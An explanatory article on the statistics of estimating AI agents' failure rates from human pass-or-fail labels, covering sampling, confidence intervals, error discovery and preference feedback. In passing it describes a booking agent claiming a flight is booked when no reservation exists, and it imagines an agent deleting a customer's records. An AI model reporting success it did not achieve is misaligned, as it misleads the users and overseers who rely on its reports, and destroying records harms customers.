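# How many human pass-or-fail labels are needed to estimate an AI agent's failure rate

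## Sampled runs, pass-or-fail labels and failure rates

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It opens files, clicks through web pages, calls other software, and uses the results to choose its next step. People who build or audit agents commonly estimate how often they fail by sampling runs, having people read each one and mark it pass or fail, and calculating the share that failed. Reading runs is slow, so they need to decide how many labels are enough. The number depends on what the labels are for, how rare failures are, and what counts as a failure.

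### What the reviewer reads

A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt by an agent at one task. It includes the messages, the agent's written reasoning, every tool call with its result, and the final state of whatever the agent was working on. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates that final state from the rest of the record. The distinction matters because a booking agent can say the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. For agents that work through a screen, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) writes the trajectory as a sequence (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T), where each s is a screenshot, each a is an action such as a click, and T, the number of actions, ranges from a handful to several hundred.

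The last screenshot is often a poor guide to what happened in a run. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, found that the decisive mistake typically came 48 steps before the end in 1,140 failed runs, which averaged 156 recorded steps. Under careful protocols, reviewers therefore read the whole record. In *OSReward*, by Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), annotators went through every screenshot, thought and action before judging. Reviewers in *RealGUINoise* (2026) got the whole record along with the task description, a rubric of success criteria and a list of unsafe actions for that task.

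*Counsel* (2026) reports that annotation took about 20 minutes per run on one set of agent tasks and 30 on a set of coding tasks. Its annotators were also checking errors that a model had flagged, so giving only a pass or fail may be faster. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours on 1,019 runs with three readers each, or about 15 minutes per reading. At 20 minutes a run, 100 labels take 33 hours and 1,000 take 333.

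### Deciding what counts as a fail

A pass-or-fail label is a person's yes-or-no judgement of whether a run met a stated criterion. The choice of criterion can change the failure rate more than sampling error does. Rosset and colleagues scored about 600 runs by a GPT-5 agent on a set of web tasks against two standards. The failure rate was 36.5% under the "process" standard, which does not penalize an agent for being blocked by a login page it had no password for. It was 60.1% under the "outcome" standard, which requires that a reasonable user would consider the task done. A model did this scoring, so these are not human labels, but the gap comes from the difference between the standards and would not shrink with more runs.

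Human labels have the same problem. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) contains 1,302 web-agent runs, for which experts answered separate questions about success, side effects and repetition. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 runs that those experts had labelled successful and counted eight as failures.

A written criterion has to settle awkward cases like these. Sun and colleagues fail an answer that the agent did not obtain or verify through its environment, even if the answer is right. Under the labelling rules in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a plan to perform an action does not establish that the agent completed it. Another team might reasonably drop the rule about right answers that the agent did not obtain or verify. Either choice is acceptable for the count, provided the team makes it before anyone starts labelling and two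 experts working separately would reach the same verdict, which is Anthropic's test of a good task.

People who leave the criterion open tend to change it as they go. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners graded a language model's attempts to pull names out of tweets. Two began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that *most* of the entries be proper nouns. Revising a criterion this way is sensible, but if it happens partway through a count, the early and late fails are judged by different criteria, and their total divided by the number of runs doesn't estimate the failure rate under either one. A practice batch helps. Zhang and colleagues used 100 runs to improve how their annotators searched the record and noted evidence, and kept the definition and decision rules unchanged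 for the full labelling.

It is less clear whether reviewers should see a model's verdict first. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators an automated verifier's reasoning, 16.6% of the outcome judgements changed, nearly all from success to failure, because the verifier had detected something the annotator missed. Seeing the model's notes may well improve the labels, but the labels are then no longer an independent check on the model. *AURA-Eval* (2026) hides model verdicts from its annotators.

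### Failures per run, per task and per action

Suppose an agent handles 90 address changes, of which two fail, and ten refunds, of which five fail. Seven of the 100 runs fail, so the failure rate per run is 7%, which is the rate users met. Averaging the two tasks' failure rates with equal weight gives 26%, which describes how the agent does across kinds of work. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents on biology data, averages three runs on each of 146 problems and then averages over the problems. The two methods give the same figure when every problem has the same number of runs, but they can differ when some tasks come up far more often than others, as in live use.

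When an agent attempts each task several times, its failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts and so passes three in a row only about 42% of the time. Its failure rate per run is 25%. Assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to fail, its failure rate per task is 58% if a task fails when any of three attempts fails, and under 2% if it fails only when all three do.

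An agent's failure rate can be much lower per action than per run. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total, and analyses 1,184 failed runs. If each of those failed runs contained exactly one decisive mistake, the failure rate would be 66% per run and under 2% per step. A bad action also doesn't always make the run fail. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), annotators marked bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones. An auditor who hears that an agent "fails 2% of the time" therefore needs to know what the 2% is a share of. Below, "failure rate" means the share of runs, in a defined population, that a correct reviewer would label fail.

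### Tuning and auditing

Advice for tuning an agent can be bad advice for auditing one, and vice versa. Tuning means changing the agent's prompt, tools or weights in response to labels, while auditing means keeping the agent fixed and using labels to estimate or bound its failure rate.

Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data. The advice is for developers who don't yet know how their product fails and must read runs to develop a criterion, so it doesn't conflict with the rule that an audit starts with a fixed one. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, have such a developer read at least 30 runs unaided, take free-form notes, and carry on to at least 100, until new runs stop revealing new failure modes (specific ways in which the agent fails).

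The choice of runs differs as well. Husain and Shankar want a varied pool that covers different users and workflows, and Anthropic suggests starting from 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. Both are good ways to find bugs, but the share of fails in either sample doesn't estimate the agent's failure rate, because a developer who looks for failures will find a lot of them. After the developer fixes the agent, the old labels describe a version that nobody runs any more, and rerunning the same cases tests the agent on exactly the problems the developer fixed, so the audit needs fresh runs.

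### The population and the random sample

Every failure rate describes a particular population of runs, which the auditor has to define, such as all runs of one version of the agent on customer requests received in September. Sometimes the population is an existing pool. GLIDE's *Agentic System Evaluation on R-Judge*, a case study for a statistics package, treats 568 agent runs that experts had labelled safe or unsafe as the whole population and tests how well 100 random labels would recover the true share. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) calls this a natural set-up for auditing, where evaluators often build the test set in advance.

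More often the auditor cares about runs that haven't happened yet. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes each of these runs as the result of two draws, first a task from a population of tasks and then a trajectory for that task, because an agent that repeats a task may take a different path and end differently. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) similarly splits the error of an estimate into the gap between the sample and the pool, and the gap between the pool and the larger population behind it. Labelling more of the pool shrinks only the first gap. If an auditor labels all 100 runs in a pool and finds four fails, the pool's failure rate is exactly 4%, but as an estimate of the agent's failure rate, that 4% is as uncertain as one from any other sample of 100 runs.

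In NIST AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

Simple random sampling gives every run in the population the same chance of selection. The auditor numbers the runs and picks them with a random number generator. The latest 100 runs are not a random sample, nor are the runs that users complained about, which over-represent severe failures. The sample can be a tiny fraction of the population. For an experiment on predicting human behaviour, *General Social Agents* (2025) drew 1,500 games at random from 883,320, under 0.2% of them, and its confidence intervals apply to the full set.

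### From a count of fails to an interval

Call the true failure rate p. If an auditor draws n runs at random and each one, independently of the others, has probability p of being a fail, then the number of fails follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k fails is

C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k of the n runs are the fails. Take a true rate of 4% and samples of 100. About one sample in five will contain exactly four fails. Around 80% will contain between two and six, and about one in 60 will contain none. Repeated or related tasks break the independence assumption, often badly, and that needs its own treatment later.

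The standard error puts a size on this scatter. A single pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p); averaging n independent results divides the variance by n; and the square root brings it back to the scale of the rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The auditor doesn't know p, so they use the sample's share of fails in its place. With 4 fails in 100 runs, that gives √(0.04 × 0.96/100), or about 2 percentage points.

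A confidence interval uses the estimate and its standard error to give a range of plausible values for the true failure rate. For 4 fails in 100, the textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.2% to 7.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method does badly on small samples and recommends the Wilson interval as one alternative. The 95% Wilson interval for the same data is about 1.6% to 9.8%. It extends further above the estimate than below it, and the agent's true failure rate could plausibly be less than half of 4% or more than double.

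If many auditors each drew their own 100 runs and computed a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 1.6% and 9.8%. Statisticians call the share of intervals that actually contain the true rate the coverage, and it can be lower than 95%. Checking coverage requires a case where the true rate is known, as it is for the R-Judge data. GLIDE drew 100 human labels from the 568 runs, computed an interval, and repeated this 1,000 times. The intervals from human labels contained the true share of unsafe runs, 52.5%, about as often as intended. These intervals account only for chance in which runs are drawn, not for reviewers who miss failures or an agent that receives different requests next month.

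The usual formula for the standard error does not include the size of the pool being sampled. People often find this hard to believe, because 100 runs out of a million seem too few to give a useful estimate. A correction for sampling from a finite pool multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of runs in the pool and n is the number labeled. For 100 labels and a pool where 4% of the runs are fails, the correction works out as follows.

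| Runs in the pool | Share labelled | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.86 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.96 |

A pool of a million runs needs almost the same number of labels as a pool of ten thousand. The finite population correction noticeably lowers that number only when the labels cover a large part of the pool, and it applies only when estimating the failure rate of that pool, not of the agent's future runs.

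The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many. With 16 fails in 400 runs, the estimate is still 4% and the Wilson interval narrows to about 2.5% to 6.4%. Halving the standard error again takes 1,600 labels and gives an interval of about 3.1% to 5.1%. At 20 minutes a run, reading 100, 400 and 1,600 runs takes about 33, 133 and 533 hours.

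Practitioners and statisticians disagree about how many runs people need to label. Some say a few dozen to a few hundred labels are enough, while others say measuring a failure rate takes hundreds or thousands. Another view is that model judges, which are language models that label runs in place of people, can reduce the number of human labels needed. Some argue that rare failures require a different sampling method, and others that no sample taken before release is enough, however large.

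## The case for small samples: finding and fixing failures with few labels

A developer improving an agent needs to know what goes wrong and what to fix first, and can often learn both from a few dozen runs. They usually don't need to know whether the agent fails 12% or 18% of the time. People can also steer an agent towards better behaviour with fewer judgements than they would need to measure how well it behaves.

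### Reading runs to find out what goes wrong

Husain and Shankar call the first stage of this work error discovery. The developer reads the first 30 runs without a model's help because a coding agent's early guesses can bias the developer, who may then miss failures that only someone who knows the product would recognise. The coding agent then searches the rest of the pool for runs that resemble those in the developer's notes, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

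AI companies recommend similar amounts of reading. OpenAI's primer for business leaders, *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), recommends reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of a system and listing the kinds of error and how often each occurs. Sometimes fewer are enough. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* reports that the team at Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry, saw clear patterns after annotating dozens of conversations in a simple viewer they had built, with a space for notes beside each conversation.

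Frequencies from so few outputs are rough. If one failure mode appears in 5 of 100 random runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate is 2.2% to 11.2%. The order of the list is more reliable. Suppose a second failure mode appears in 15 of the same 100 runs, and no run shows both. If the two were equally common, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the developer can start on the second with some confidence.

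Anthropic says 20 to 50 tasks are enough early in development because each change to an agent tends to have a large effect then. On 50 tasks, raising the pass rate from 50% to 80% increases the expected number of passes from 25 to 40, which is hard to miss. Raising it from 90% to 92% adds only one expected pass, which would easily be lost in random variation. Anthropic therefore says that more mature agents may need larger tests.

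Close reading can also reveal faults in an evaluation that extra runs would not, because more runs make a score more precise without correcting its errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the listed answer was 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. After the team fixed these bugs and ran the model inside less restrictive software, it scored 95%.

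Anthropic's developer documentation also gives advice that seems to conflict with this. It tells developers to prefer a large number of automatically graded questions to a smaller number graded by hand. One of its examples is a set of 1,000 tweets with human-labelled sentiments, where a program only has to check whether the model's answer matches the label. That works because developers know in advance what a wrong answer looks like. With a new agent, nobody has yet listed the ways it can fail, and a program can only check for failures that someone has thought of. Reading a few dozen runs first and automating the grading afterwards is consistent with both pieces of advice.

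### The chance of seeing a failure mode

How much a developer can expect to find depends on how common each failure mode is. If a mode affects a share p of runs, one random run misses it with probability 1 − p. All of n independent runs miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the failure mode | Chance of seeing it in 30 runs | In 100 runs | In 300 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
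|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 9.5% | 26% | 2,995 |

A developer who reads 30 runs will probably see a failure mode that affects one run in 20, and one who reads 100 runs almost certainly will. Even with 100 runs, the developer has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a failure mode that affects one run in 100, and about a 90% chance of missing one that affects one run in 1,000.

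Missing the rarer modes matters less than it might appear from the table, at least in terms of the number of failures. Suppose an agent has 18 failure modes. Three affect 5% of runs each, five affect 1% each, and ten affect 0.1% each. If no run shows more than one mode, the agent's failure rate is 21%. On average, a developer will find only about seven of the 18 modes in 100 random runs, but these will mostly be the more common ones and will account for about 87% of the agent's failures. Fixing all seven for good would reduce the failure rate from 21% to about 3%. Even with 30 runs, the developer would find about four modes on average, accounting for 62% of the failures.

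Some failures are worse than others, which keeps me from calling this the best argument for small samples. A small random sample finds failures in proportion to how often they happen, regardless of the damage they do. Any of the ten rarest modes in this example might be the one where the agent deletes a customer's records.

The formula also assumes that the reader notices every failure. Annotators do overlook failures, as Rosset and colleagues found when they showed people a verifier's reasoning. If a reader notices a failure mode only half the time, the chance of finding one that occurs in 5% of runs drops from 79% to 53% in a sample of 30.

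A developer can do better than random sampling if they know where to look. Suppose refunds make up 1% of an agent's requests, and one refund in ten goes wrong in a particular way. That failure affects only 0.1% of all runs, so 30 random runs have a 3% chance of revealing it, compared with 96% for 30 refund runs. So it makes sense that Husain and Shankar want a varied pool of runs for error discovery.

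### Knowing when to stop reading

Husain and Shankar's rule is to stop once new runs reveal no new failure modes and don't change the description of known ones, a point that qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. They don't specify how many such runs in a row are enough, and the number matters a lot.

If undiscovered failure modes together affect a share u of runs, the probability that m random runs show none of them is (1 − u)ᵐ. In the 18-mode example, the modes still undiscovered after 100 runs affect 3% of runs. A developer who reads another 20 runs has a 54% chance of finding nothing new, and might well conclude that they had seen every mode. With another 100 runs instead of 20, that chance falls to about 5%, so it takes about 100 runs without a new mode to suggest that the undiscovered modes affect less than 3% of runs.

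A quicker check is the Good–Turing estimate of the share of runs that contain failure modes nobody has seen yet. To calculate it, a developer counts the failure modes that have appeared in exactly one run and divides by the number of runs sampled. In the 18-mode example, an average of about three modes will have appeared exactly once after 100 runs, which gives an estimate of 3%, close to the true value. If eight modes have each appeared in a single run out of 100, roughly 8% of runs probably contain a failure mode the developer hasn't seen, and they should keep reading. The estimate is noisy with so few runs, and it requires a random sample.

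That last requirement is easy to break under Husain and Shankar's procedure. After the first 30 runs, a coding agent picks many of the runs the developer reads, choosing ones that resemble known failures. Those runs help define what a failure mode includes, but they are unlikely to reveal an unrelated one, so a developer who applies the stopping rule to them will probably stop too soon. Mixing in randomly drawn runs and applying the rule only to those would avoid the problem.

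### Labels for a repeatable test

The second stage turns the list of failure modes into automatic checks. Husain and Shankar recommend ordinary code for failures that a fixed rule can detect, such as a tool call with the wrong arguments. A handful of passes and fails can be enough to test a simple check. They recommend a model judge for failures that take judgement to detect, with 100 to 200 labels from a trusted expert for each failure mode. They set aside 10% to 20% of these labels as possible examples for the judge's prompt, use 40% to 45% to refine the judge, and keep the remaining 40% to 45% for a single final test.

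Their own targets suggest using the upper part of that range. They aim for 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails in each of the two larger portions. With 100 labels, each of those portions holds at most 45 runs, which is too few for 30 passes and 30 fails. Getting 60 runs into each portion takes at least 134 labels, or 150 if each portion is 40% of the total.

It also takes at least 60 examples of the failure, and reading runs at random won't produce that many unless the failure is common. For a failure that affects 5% of runs, a developer would need to read around 1,200 random runs to find 60 examples, which would take 400 hours at 20 minutes each. A developer who has a coding agent search for likely fails can label 150 runs instead, which takes 50 hours. However, the share of fails among those runs then reflects the search, not the behaviour of the agent being tested.

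If five failure modes each need a model judge, the judges together require 500 to 1,000 labels. Two things can reduce the work: Husain and Shankar reuse labels from error discovery where they fit, and one reading of a run can produce a label for several modes. Even so, the whole programme requires more than the roughly one hundred labels needed for error discovery.

The third stage is a set of cases that the developer reruns after every change. It often grows to 100 or more cases, depending on how many are needed to cover important workflows and known failures. Anthropic warns that if a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, they may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. This warning applies to any set built mainly from failures. Anthropic's own web search tests included questions that the model should answer from memory, and getting the balance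 right still took many rounds of refinement.

### Steering an agent with comparisons

Developers can also train an agent directly on human judgements, rather than reading runs and fixing it by hand. The best-known experiment of this kind predates today's language-model agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. People could also declare a tie or say they couldn't compare the two. A neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict their answers by scoring each clip, and the agent learned by trial and error to earn high scores.

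Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for a set of simulated robotics tasks. They also taught agents new behaviours, including a backflip, with about an hour of human time, which at that pace is roughly 700 to 1,200 comparisons. People could recognise a good backflip when they saw one, so nobody had to define it mathematically.

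*Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) later used fewer judgements. An agent trained on a video demonstration and 350 human ratings did one more backflip than an agent trained on 350 annotations by Christiano's method, so methods other than comparisons can also get a lot out of a few hundred judgements.

These counts don't apply to agents that do office work or write code. Reading one of their full runs takes about 20 minutes, much longer than judging a one-second clip of a robot. If each of 700 comparisons involved two new runs, the reading alone would take 467 hours. Christiano and colleagues' agents also practiced mostly without human feedback, which covered less than 1% of their interactions with their environments. "Few labels" in this research means few relative to the training, which could be very long.

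### Comparisons and pass-or-fail labels

A comparison and a pass-or-fail label carry different information, and the standard mathematics of comparisons shows how. Christiano and colleagues use a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores that the reward model gives to clips A and B, then the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

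Only the difference between the two scores appears in the formula. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. The chance is also 88% if A scores −1 and B scores −3. If a run is acceptable when its score is above zero, both runs are acceptable in the first case and neither is in the second, but people's answers would look the same. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons don't determine where the scale's zero lies, and they set the average score to zero. This does no harm in training, since an agent that seeks the highest score behaves the same wherever the zero is. But comparisons alone can't give a failure rate, however many there are, because they don't show which scores are above zero.

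Pass-or-fail labels have the opposite weakness, because they record whether each run met the criterion but not which of two passing runs was better. They also become less informative for tuning as the agent improves. When 96% of runs pass, a developer can guess almost every label in advance, and each label carries about a quarter of a bit of information on average. A comparison the developer can't predict can carry up to one bit.

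Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, compared the two kinds of feedback for the same amount of a person's time. Their agent drove a car in a simulated racing game. For one version, a person labelled individual moments of driving as good, neutral or unsafe, at 1.66 seconds each. For another, the person chose the better of two clips, at about seven seconds per choice. The best version trained on labels used 2,205 of them (about 61 minutes), and the best version trained on comparisons used 500 (about 59 minutes). From 20 minutes of feedback onwards, the agents trained on comparisons drove considerably better than the one trained on labels that took the person the same time.

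But plain comparisons made no clear difference to safety, which Kazantzidis and colleagues measured by how much of the time the car spent on the grass or kerb. So they first asked the person whether each clip was safe, and asked for a choice between the clips only if both were. This raised the total time to about 66 minutes for 500 pairs, and the car then spent significantly less time on the grass than it did after plain comparisons. It also slowed down for bends, and covered less of the track as a result.

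The added question is in effect a pass-or-fail label. The car learned to drive well from the comparisons, but it needed explicit yes-or-no judgements to learn that leaving the road was worse than driving slowly. The experiment is limited evidence about office agents because the labels applied to moments rather than whole runs, each model had only ten test drives, and driving in a racing game is very different from booking flights. Still, the result fits the mathematics, since an agent can't learn from a comparison between two unsafe clips that both were unsafe.

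Small sets of safety labels must also contain few mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the answers they had collected. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the version with safety questions got only slightly worse. When they changed answers about pairs that contained an unsafe clip, it was somewhat robust to up to 10% wrong answers but broke down above 15%.

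### Choosing takes fewer answers than measuring

Steering takes few labels partly because it is often a choice among options. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of options left, so five error-free answers could in principle identify the best of 20, since 2⁵ is 32. But five pass-or-fail labels provide very little information about a failure rate. An agent that fails 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing five runs in a row.

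In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) came close to that ideal with real people. For each request, their system generates 20 written answers or 40 images and shows the user two at a time. It assumes each choice reliably reflects the user's taste, and rules out every description of that taste that would have predicted the opposite choice. It then pairs the response it currently ranks highest with the one that could still beat it by the most.

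They tested this with 960 participants and counted how often people preferred the system's final pick to the model's default response. On questions about food, with participants playing an assigned character, the figure was 82.5% after five comparisons and 89.2% after ten. When the system chose its pairs at random, the figure after ten comparisons was 78.3%. People preferred an answer drawn at random from the pool to the default 44.2% of the time. The benefit of choosing pairs carefully was less clear for images, where participants followed their own taste. Twenty carefully chosen comparisons gave 82.4% and 20 random ones gave 79.2%, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure.

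A handful of comparisons helped a lot, and choosing them well sometimes helped more. But the system only selects from existing responses and doesn't train anything. It will still select one if all 20 answers are bad.

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) use the same idea to train agents. They collect a batch of pairs of trajectories, then ask for judgments only on the pairs that differ in ways earlier answers revealed least about. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, this took significantly fewer comparisons than asking about every pair, and the resulting agent did at least as well. The answers came from the task's own scoring formula, so the experiment did not test how the method handles tired or inconsistent people. The paper also cites a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons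 has to grow in proportion to the number of training rounds, so choosing pairs well can save labels but is not guaranteed to.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most. In some tasks, this made the agent worse than asking about random pairs. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a more careful estimate of the reward model's uncertainty and mixes questions about strong candidates with questions about uncertain ones. In tests on a mathematical function with two variables, an even mix needed the fewest questions. With five variables, the method reached an older method's final error with 200 fewer questions. With ten variables, the researchers allowed it 4,000 questions. What counts as a small number of comparisons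 depends heavily on how many things about the agent could change.

### Why tuning labels flatter the result

A developer who tunes an agent by hand also chooses among options. They try several prompts, label some runs of each, and keep the prompt that did best. This is a sensible way to choose a prompt, but the winning prompt's score is a bad estimate of its future performance.

Suppose a developer compares ten variants of an agent, each with a true pass rate of 80%, by labeling 50 separate runs of each. Each score has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the scores will differ by chance. If the developer picks the variant with the highest score, that score will be about 88% on average, which implies a failure rate of 12% when the true rate is 20%. The highest score will be at least 84% about 97% of the time.

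More labels reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 200 runs of each variant, or 2,000 labels in all, the winning score still averages about 84%. Trying more variants makes the problem worse. If the developer scores all the variants on the same 50 tasks, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the winner's advantage is somewhat smaller.

The labels are still useful for choosing between variants. Suppose one of the ten variants has a true pass rate of 90% and the others 80%. With 50 runs each, the better variant will get the highest score outright about 59% of the time and tie for first another 14%. Picking at random would find it 10% of the time. Labelling the runs therefore helps the developer a lot, as long as they don't quote the winning score as the agent's pass rate.

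The remedy is to label a fresh sample of runs after the tuning is over. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, includes this in its guidance for evaluators. The evaluator works through a set of development tasks, identifies the most important causes of failure and fixes them. The evaluator can correct spurious failures, which come from the test set-up and not from the model. For real failures, METR tells evaluators to do their best on the development tasks and then leave alone any that remain in the final test.

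Husain and Shankar's final test for a model judge follows the same principle, and it is important that the test is run only once. A developer who changes the agent after seeing the held-out failures needs another fresh sample. A team that expects several rounds of fixes should plan for several fresh samples, or save the held-out runs until it believes the fixes are finished.

A fresh sample removes the bias that comes from picking a winner, but it is as imprecise as any other sample of its size. If the winning variant fails 10 of 50 new runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate goes from 11% to 33%.

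## The case for larger samples: how precisely labels fix a failure rate

If an auditor reports that an agent fails 20% of the time, readers will take the figure as a measurement, even if it comes from only 50 runs. People who argue for larger samples want every stated failure rate to come with an interval narrow enough to act on. Reporting an interval requires no extra labels, but making it that narrow usually takes hundreds of labels in total.

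Very small samples can give very wide intervals. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language-model agents to generate control policies for robots, bases each success rate on ten trials and lists the Wilson interval for every possible number of successes. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, and five with a failure rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, informally searched psychology articles that used language models and reported how accurate their classifications were. Fewer than half gave an interval or any other measure of uncertainty.

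### Four ways to compute the interval

Write k for the number of fails, n for the number of labels and p̂ for the observed share k/n. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The textbook interval, also called the normal-approximation or Wald interval, is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

This formula estimates the uncertainty of the observed share from the share itself, which gives badly wrong intervals when there are no fails. With 0 fails in 20 runs, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the agent could still fail in later runs. Larger samples can have the same problem. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors in model-written text, gives the example of 180 failures in 180 attempts, where the textbook interval is 100% to 100% and the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%.

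The Wilson interval avoids this by comparing the sample with each possible true rate, using the standard error that the true rate would imply. Take 4 fails in 100. If the true rate were 9%, the standard error would be 2.9 percentage points and the observed 4% would be 1.7 standard errors too low, which is unremarkable. If the true rate were 10%, the standard error would be 3 points and the observed 4% would be 2 standard errors too low, just past the cut-off of 1.96. The interval therefore includes 9% and excludes 10%. Solving for the rates that sit exactly on the cut-off gives its two ends:

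(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With no fails, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 20 runs, the upper end is 3.84/23.84, or 16%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval does without the normal curve and uses binomial probabilities directly. Its ends are the two rates that satisfy

P(k or more fails, if the true rate is p_lower) = 0.025
P(k or fewer fails, if the true rate is p_upper) = 0.025.

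When k is zero, the lower end is 0. For 0 fails in 20, the upper end solves (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 16.8%. This method's coverage never falls below 95%, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

The last method is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate before anyone has labelled a run, called the prior, and updates it with the labels to get another distribution, called the posterior. If the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the posterior is a Beta distribution,

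Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1),

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Unlike a confidence interval, this one really does have a 95% chance of containing the true rate, provided the prior is a fair description of what was known beforehand.

| Method | 0 fails in 20 | 4 fails in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 0.2% to 7.8% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
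| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

Three of the methods give nearly the same interval. The normal approximation's upper limit is about two percentage points lower, and the upper limit matters most to anyone worried about failures. An auditor who finds no failures often wants only an upper limit, which requires a slightly different calculation, described in the next section.

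### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), for 80,000 data sets in all. They computed intervals with every method at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Five repeats with fresh random numbers barely changed the results.

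At 100 results, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with smaller samples. The bootstrap, which resamples the labels many times to see how much the share of fails varies, also did badly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either over Clopper–Pearson intervals, which they consider too wide in practice.

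They also found the problem in real test results from 20 tasks in which agents had to spell out strings by calling a separate tool for each letter. Some textbook intervals had zero width, and others went below 0% or above 100%. With 100 labels, the lower end of the textbook interval is below 0% when there are one to three fails.

The gap between 95% and 92.5% is an average over all true failure rates from 0% to 100%, but agents that anyone would consider releasing don't have rates spread evenly across that range. Suppose the true failure rate is 4% and the auditor labels 100 runs. Adding up the binomial probabilities shows that the textbook interval contains the true rate 90.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the Wilson and Beta intervals and 96.4% for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

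When the textbook interval misses the true failure rate, it is usually too low. About 8.7% of samples contain at most one fail, and the textbook interval from such a sample lies entirely below the true rate. It lies entirely above the true rate in only 0.7% of samples. If an auditor uses the textbook formula on a fairly reliable agent, the errors will therefore mostly make the agent look more reliable than it is. The Wilson interval misses mostly in the other direction. It is too low in 1.7% of samples and too high in 4.8%.

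Anglin's simulations, which covered samples of 10 to 250 and success rates of 50% to 95%, support the same conclusion. With fewer than 50 results and a high success rate, the textbook interval's coverage was often below 90%, and sometimes 60% or less.

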